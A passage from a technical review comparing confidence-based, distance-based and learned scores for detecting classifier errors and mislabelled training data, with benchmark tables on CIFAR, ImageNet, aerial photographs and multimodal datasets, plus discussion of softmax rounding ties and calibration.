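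No method from the literature beat softmax confidence across this range. In nearly every test without new classes, the best or close to best method was either plain softmax confidence or softmax confidence averaged over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off.

The results for Mahalanobis distance, which they computed in the Vision Transformer's embedding, follow a pattern. These are the AURC values, multiplied by 1,000, for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100:

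| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| From the same source | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New kinds of object within known categories | 70.0 | 158 |
| Mixed with photographs from other classes | 255 | 222 |

Softmax confidence did best in all 12 tests where every image belonged to a known class. Mahalanobis distance did best in most of the tests with new classes. This matches the earlier teapot calculation, in which distance adds information mainly when some items belong to none of the classes. The tests with new classes were a little easier than selecting from a real pool, because they left out the classifier's mistakes on familiar classes and a score only had to reject images from new ones.

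Jaeger and colleagues also explain why distance scores have a better reputation than you would expect from these numbers. Outlier detection research measures how well a score spots unusual images, not wrong labels. If a classifier correctly recognises an ape of an unfamiliar species, a score does better on an outlier test by rejecting the image, but a selector that rejects it discards a correct label.

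Learned scores had mixed results as well. ConfidNet trains an extra network on the classifier's embeddings to predict the probability the classifier gave the true class, much as a trust function predicts correctness. Its AURC was half that of softmax confidence on tissue slides (5.0 against 10.1), but more than double on wildlife pictures (143 against 62). *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the later literature and reports that elaborate alternatives rarely do better, and that no single score was best throughout a medical benchmark with shifted data.

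### Ties at a confidence of exactly 1

Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the logits. Computers usually store numbers with 32 bits, which rounds 1.00000005 to 1, so the confidence comes out as exactly 1 once the gap passes about 17. A label with a gap of 18 ties with one with a gap of 25, although the model assigns the first about 1,100 times the probability of being wrong. Ties begin at a gap of about 8 with 16-bit numbers and about 37 with 64-bit numbers.

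| Classifier and data | Labels with a rounding error, 32 bits | AUC, 32 bits | AUC, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 82% | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet photographs | 53% | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Vision Transformer, house numbers | 47% | 0.836 | 0.881 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 30% | 0.901 | 0.903 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 0.937 | 0.937 |

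Ties do little harm if almost all the tied labels are right, which is probably why the AUC hardly changed on CIFAR-100. They did a lot of harm on CIFAR-10, where a selector using 32-bit arithmetic to keep the top half of the labels would have to pick them at random from the 82% tied at the top.

A distance score has no such ties, so it can beat a rounded softmax score without containing better information. Older comparisons on very confident networks are therefore hard to trust unless their treatment of rounding is documented. Converting the logits to 64 bits, or dividing them by a temperature, before the softmax fixes the problem. Converting the probabilities afterwards does not help because they have already been rounded. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) lists the same saturation among the known failures of softmax confidence, so the problem is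 not confined to images.

### Newer error-detection tests

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, ran 20 scores on five ImageNet classifiers. Each classifier labelled 77 altered test sets: 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find hard, and a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The table gives the average AUC for three of the classifiers:

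| Score | Vision Transformer | ConvNeXt | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

No distance score beat softmax confidence on its own. The trust score, which compares the predicted class with the others, came closest. Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance on the Vision Transformer but did reasonably well on the other two networks, so a good result on one network is weak evidence of a good result on another.

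The trust score matched or beat softmax confidence in 130 of the 385 combinations of classifier and test set by excess AURC, but in only 17 by AUC. AURC gives more weight to the highest-ranked predictions, so the trust score may do relatively well there. Ties caused by rounding the softmax scores could also produce this pattern.

CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, adds a distance to softmax confidence:

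1. Take the embeddings of the training images that the classifier labelled correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Remove these directions from every embedding.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from what is left to the 100th-nearest correct training image of the predicted class.
3. Replace this distance with the share of correctly labelled validation images that lie at least about as far out. Convert the softmax confidence into a share in the same way.
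4. Add the logarithms of the two shares, with weights chosen to give the best AUC on the validation images.

The main directions separate the classes, but the softmax already uses them, so removing them from a distance score is less wasteful than it sounds. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all the training images raised the AUC of a distance score by 5.6 points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence. In the combination, the distance score still added information about how unusual the image looked in ways that the classifier ignores.

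Measured by excess AURC, CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations, and its worst loss was negligible. The gains were small, though, and they shrank as softmax confidence improved. For example, of two versions of the same Vision Transformer, the one whose confidence had an AUC of 0.878 on ordinary images gained 0.08 points on the altered ones, while the one with 0.865 gained 0.42. The method also cannot catch an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

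Gogulapati got the opposite result on CIFAR-10, where combining the two signals made selection worse, mainly among the most confident labels. The top 70% of labels included 111 wrong ones when ranked by the combined score and 43 when ranked by softmax confidence. For the top 90%, the figures were 286 and 283. The method of combining the signals probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Gogulapati's weighted sum let distance outweigh small differences between high confidences. CANARY's conversion to shares spreads out high confidences, and choosing the weight by AUC lets it rely almost entirely on confidence when distance doesn't help.

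*A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a score that combines the class probabilities with a weight for each pair of classes, learned from examples of right and wrong predictions. The score is the sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × weight over all ordered pairs, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities of the two classes, and a high total means that the label is suspect. Suppose a classifier often confuses cats with dogs but hardly ever cats with trucks, so the weights are 1 and 0.1. A label with 0.9 on cat and 0.1 on dog scores 0.18. With the 0.1 on truck instead, it scores 0.018, although its confidence and entropy are the same.

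One study compared its own score with softmax confidence and two other methods in 20 combinations of network, dataset and training method. It measured the share of wrong labels that remain when the cutoff is set to keep 95% of the right ones. The study's score did best in 11 of the 20 combinations, but AUC was similar for all the methods. The score needs a few hundred to a few thousand human-labelled examples, which a project could instead use to choose a cutoff or as more training data.

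### Confident learning and area under the margin

Label cleaning needs the classifier's probability for the given label rather than its largest probability, because the classifier might choose a different label. A network trained on a wrong label may also have memorised it. Two popular methods handle this differently.

Confident learning uses cross-validation. It splits the dataset into parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses that classifier's probabilities for the part left out, so no label can affect the prediction for its own item. (*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) calls this a design choice and asks whether the method really needs it.) The next steps are:

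1. For each class, average the probability of that class over the items labelled with it. This is the class's threshold.
2. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable.
3. Count how often items with each given label end up in each class. Cases in which the two differ are probable errors.
4. Scale the counts up to the whole dataset to estimate the number of wrong labels, and remove that many.

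Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for cat and 0.6 for dog. An image labelled "cat" with a probability of 0.65 for dog and 0.35 for cat passes only the dog threshold, so it counts as a dog mislabelled as a cat. An image labelled "dog" with 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog passes neither threshold and is not counted. Separate thresholds allow for a classifier that is usually less confident about dogs, which is a common problem with minority classes.

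Area under the margin (AUM) instead measures how well the network fits each label throughout training. After each pass through the data, it subtracts the largest other logit from the logit of the given label, then averages these margins over all passes. Suppose an image with a correct label has margins of 1, 3 and 5 over three passes, and one with a wrong label has margins of −2, −1 and 4. After the last pass, the network fits both labels almost equally well, but the average margins are 3 and 0.33.

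AUM sets its cutoff by assigning some images to an invented extra class. The network can only memorise these labels, so their margins indicate what to expect from mislabelled images. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) gives the usual cutoff as the 99th percentile of these images' AUM values.

### Label cleaning with artificial errors

Kröber and colleagues compared both methods with TopoFilter, which keeps the largest connected group of neighbours in each class. They used two collections of aerial and satellite photographs with reliable labels and about equally large classes. They changed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the training labels, either at random or so that some classes were more likely to be confused than others. This gave 24 settings, each with three runs. The table counts the settings in which each method came first or last:

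| Result | TopoFilter | AUM | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the largest share of the wrong labels | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| Left the fewest wrong labels in the kept set | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Best final accuracy | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Worst final accuracy | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The neighbour method cleaned the data best. It gave the best final classifier more often than any other method, but also the worst. With 70% wrong labels, TopoFilter and AUM flagged so many examples that in some cases less than a tenth of the training set remained. The remaining labels were cleaner, but there were too few to train on. Confident learning removed fewer examples and did best in those settings, except when the errors were concentrated in a few pairs of classes. In that case, cleaning usually made the final classifier worse.

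At lower error rates, all three methods helped. The average accuracy gain across methods and settings was 2.6 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, which recovered most of the 3.7 points lost to the errors. The gain rose to 11.2 points with 30% wrong labels and 15.5 points with 50%.

These results favour using neighbours over class probabilities, but the methods compared also differ in other ways. TopoFilter repeats its filtering every five passes while the network is still improving, whereas confident learning filters once. The label errors also didn't depend on what each image showed, which makes them easier for a neighbour check to find.

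### Label cleaning with real errors

Real errors tend to fall on ambiguous items, but confident learning still worked well on crowd workers' mistakes in labelling small photographs. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that the method separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of at least 0.967 on every version of CIFAR-10 with artificial or crowd workers' errors, and 0.925 on a crowd-labelled CIFAR-100. On that CIFAR-100 set, it estimated an error rate of 34.7%, while the true rate was 41.3%.

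Confident learning did much worse on scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that a review of all 40,000 test pages in a collection sorted by document type found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated the rate at 2% to 6%, depending on the model, and at its default settings found less than a quarter of the bad labels. Its ranking was still useful. When the researchers took as many pages from the top of the list as there were bad labels, 35% to 40% of those pages had bad labels, about three times the share in a random sample. The method probably did poorly because the classifier had learned the same labeling mistakes in training and so agreed with the bad labels.

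In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) tested AUM, the training loss and two scores that use models trained without the example being scored. They used 19 text and tabular datasets with labels produced by rules. Between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong. For each score, they removed the most suspicious 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the examples, trained a simple classifier on the rest, and kept the version that did best on clean validation data.

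Without calibration, these detectors removed minority-class examples too readily. In a set of text messages, the five that AUM ranked most suspicious were all labelled "spam", the minority class, and three really were spam. Calibrating the underlying model on human-labelled examples fixed the imbalance and significantly improved the final classifier with all four detectors. A few dozen examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred.

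The earlier finding that recalibration barely changes a ranking need not hold for these detectors, because they score a given label, which may not be the model's own choice. Suppose one message is labelled "spam" and has a spam probability of 0.4, and another is labelled "legitimate" and has a spam probability of 0.5. The given labels have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, so the first looks less reliable. If the model underrates spam and calibration raises the two spam probabilities to 0.7 and 0.8, the given labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, so the second now looks less reliable.

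In Chibane and colleagues' tests, detectors calibrated with faulty labels did worse than uncalibrated ones about as often as they did better. These results don't support their conclusion that calibration also helps when the calibration labels contain errors. The improvement therefore depends on a small clean sample. They didn't test any distance-based detector.

### A comparison on mixed media

Zou and Xia compared selectors on seven datasets that combine images, text, audio or video. Six had artificial errors in 40% or 50% of the labels and one had real errors. Most of the experiments used fixed, pretrained encoders and trained only the layers on top of them. They compared the final accuracy of REFINE, their own method, with that of several others:

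- *AUM*, as above.
- *DIST*, which keeps a label if its probability exceeds a cutoff based on the model's past confidence in that example.
- *FINE*, which scores an example by its alignment with the main direction of its class.

These are average accuracies over six kinds and levels of artificial error:

| Dataset | No selection | AUM | DIST | FINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food photographs with text | 80.6% | 79.5% | 83.9% | 81.2% |
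| Intentions in conversation | 33.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% | 31.6% |
| Aerial photographs with captions | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Video clips with sound | 66.5% | 67.5% | 68.1% | 66.9% |
| Products in a web shop | 70.9% | 72.2% | 71.5% | 71.1% |

DIST, the confidence method, beat FINE on all five datasets. The gap was widest when the errors swapped related classes, such as waffles and pancakes. With these errors in the food photographs, FINE reached 69.1% and DIST 81.0%. Zou and Xia's formula predicts this weakness in FINE, since related classes point in similar directions. REFINE, which looks for directions that set a class apart from the others, reached 85.3%. It had the highest average on every dataset, so the weakness comes more from FINE's formula than from embeddings in general. DIST had some advantage because Zou and Xia set it up using the range of the true error rate.

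An embedding can also help identify correct labels that have a high training loss. On the food photographs with half of the labels wrong, 11% of the correct labels were hard, meaning their training loss was above the median for the whole dataset. A rule that keeps the half with the lowest loss would discard all of these. REFINE kept 56% of them, mostly because the image or the text, but not both, supported the label.

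On the dataset with real errors, only FINE and REFINE beat training on every label, and Zou and Xia take this as a sign that embeddings work well on real errors. The evidence is weak, because accuracy was 60.4% without selection, 60.7% with FINE and 61.0% with REFINE, and each figure varied by 0.7 to 1.0 points between runs. AUM's larger drop, to 58.9%, is more convincing.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

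One reason is where the label comes from. In error detection, the classifier itself produces the label, so a distance in its own embedding adds little information beyond its confidence. In label cleaning, the label comes from elsewhere, and a network that trains on it gradually becomes confident in it, whether or not it is correct. A pretrained embedding was not trained on the label, which should help distance here, though the mixed-media results show that a confidence method can still win. Labels from a weaker model lie between the two cases, and there the trust functions of the last section usually beat the teacher's confidence, by about a point in the fairest tests.

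In the first round of self-training, the classifier labels data it has never seen, as in error detection. Later rounds are like label cleaning, because the classifier has trained on the labels it kept and its confidence in them is no longer independent evidence. The error-detection benchmarks therefore apply best to the first round.

Which method works better also depends on how the data changes. Softmax confidence did better than distance alone on corrupted images and new varieties of a known class. Distance did better on images from none of the classes, which label-cleaning tests rarely include.

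Class balance affects both kinds of test. Like precision and coverage, AUC and AURC can look good even when a score discards most of the minority class. Calibrated detectors were clearly better than uncalibrated ones on imbalanced data, but the tests with imbalanced classes did not include distance, and Kröber and colleagues used balanced classes. It is still unclear whether neighbours or calibrated confidence protect a rare class better.

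Finally, the tests define success differently. Error-detection studies measure only how good the ranking is, while label-cleaning studies usually train a final model, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee a good model. TopoFilter could leave the cleanest labels and still produce the worst classifier, and the cut statistic could keep only correct labels on the Tetris shapes and still do worse than using all the labels. A selector with a slightly worse ranking may keep more of the hard examples that a new model can learn from.

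The studies above each cover one or two parts of the test closest to ordinary machine labelling, but none covers all of it. In that test, a classifier trained on a few human labels would label an imbalanced pool that includes some examples from outside its classes. Softmax confidence in 64-bit arithmetic, a neighbour check in a separate embedding, and a combination of the two would each select the same number of labels. A new model would then be trained on each selected set.
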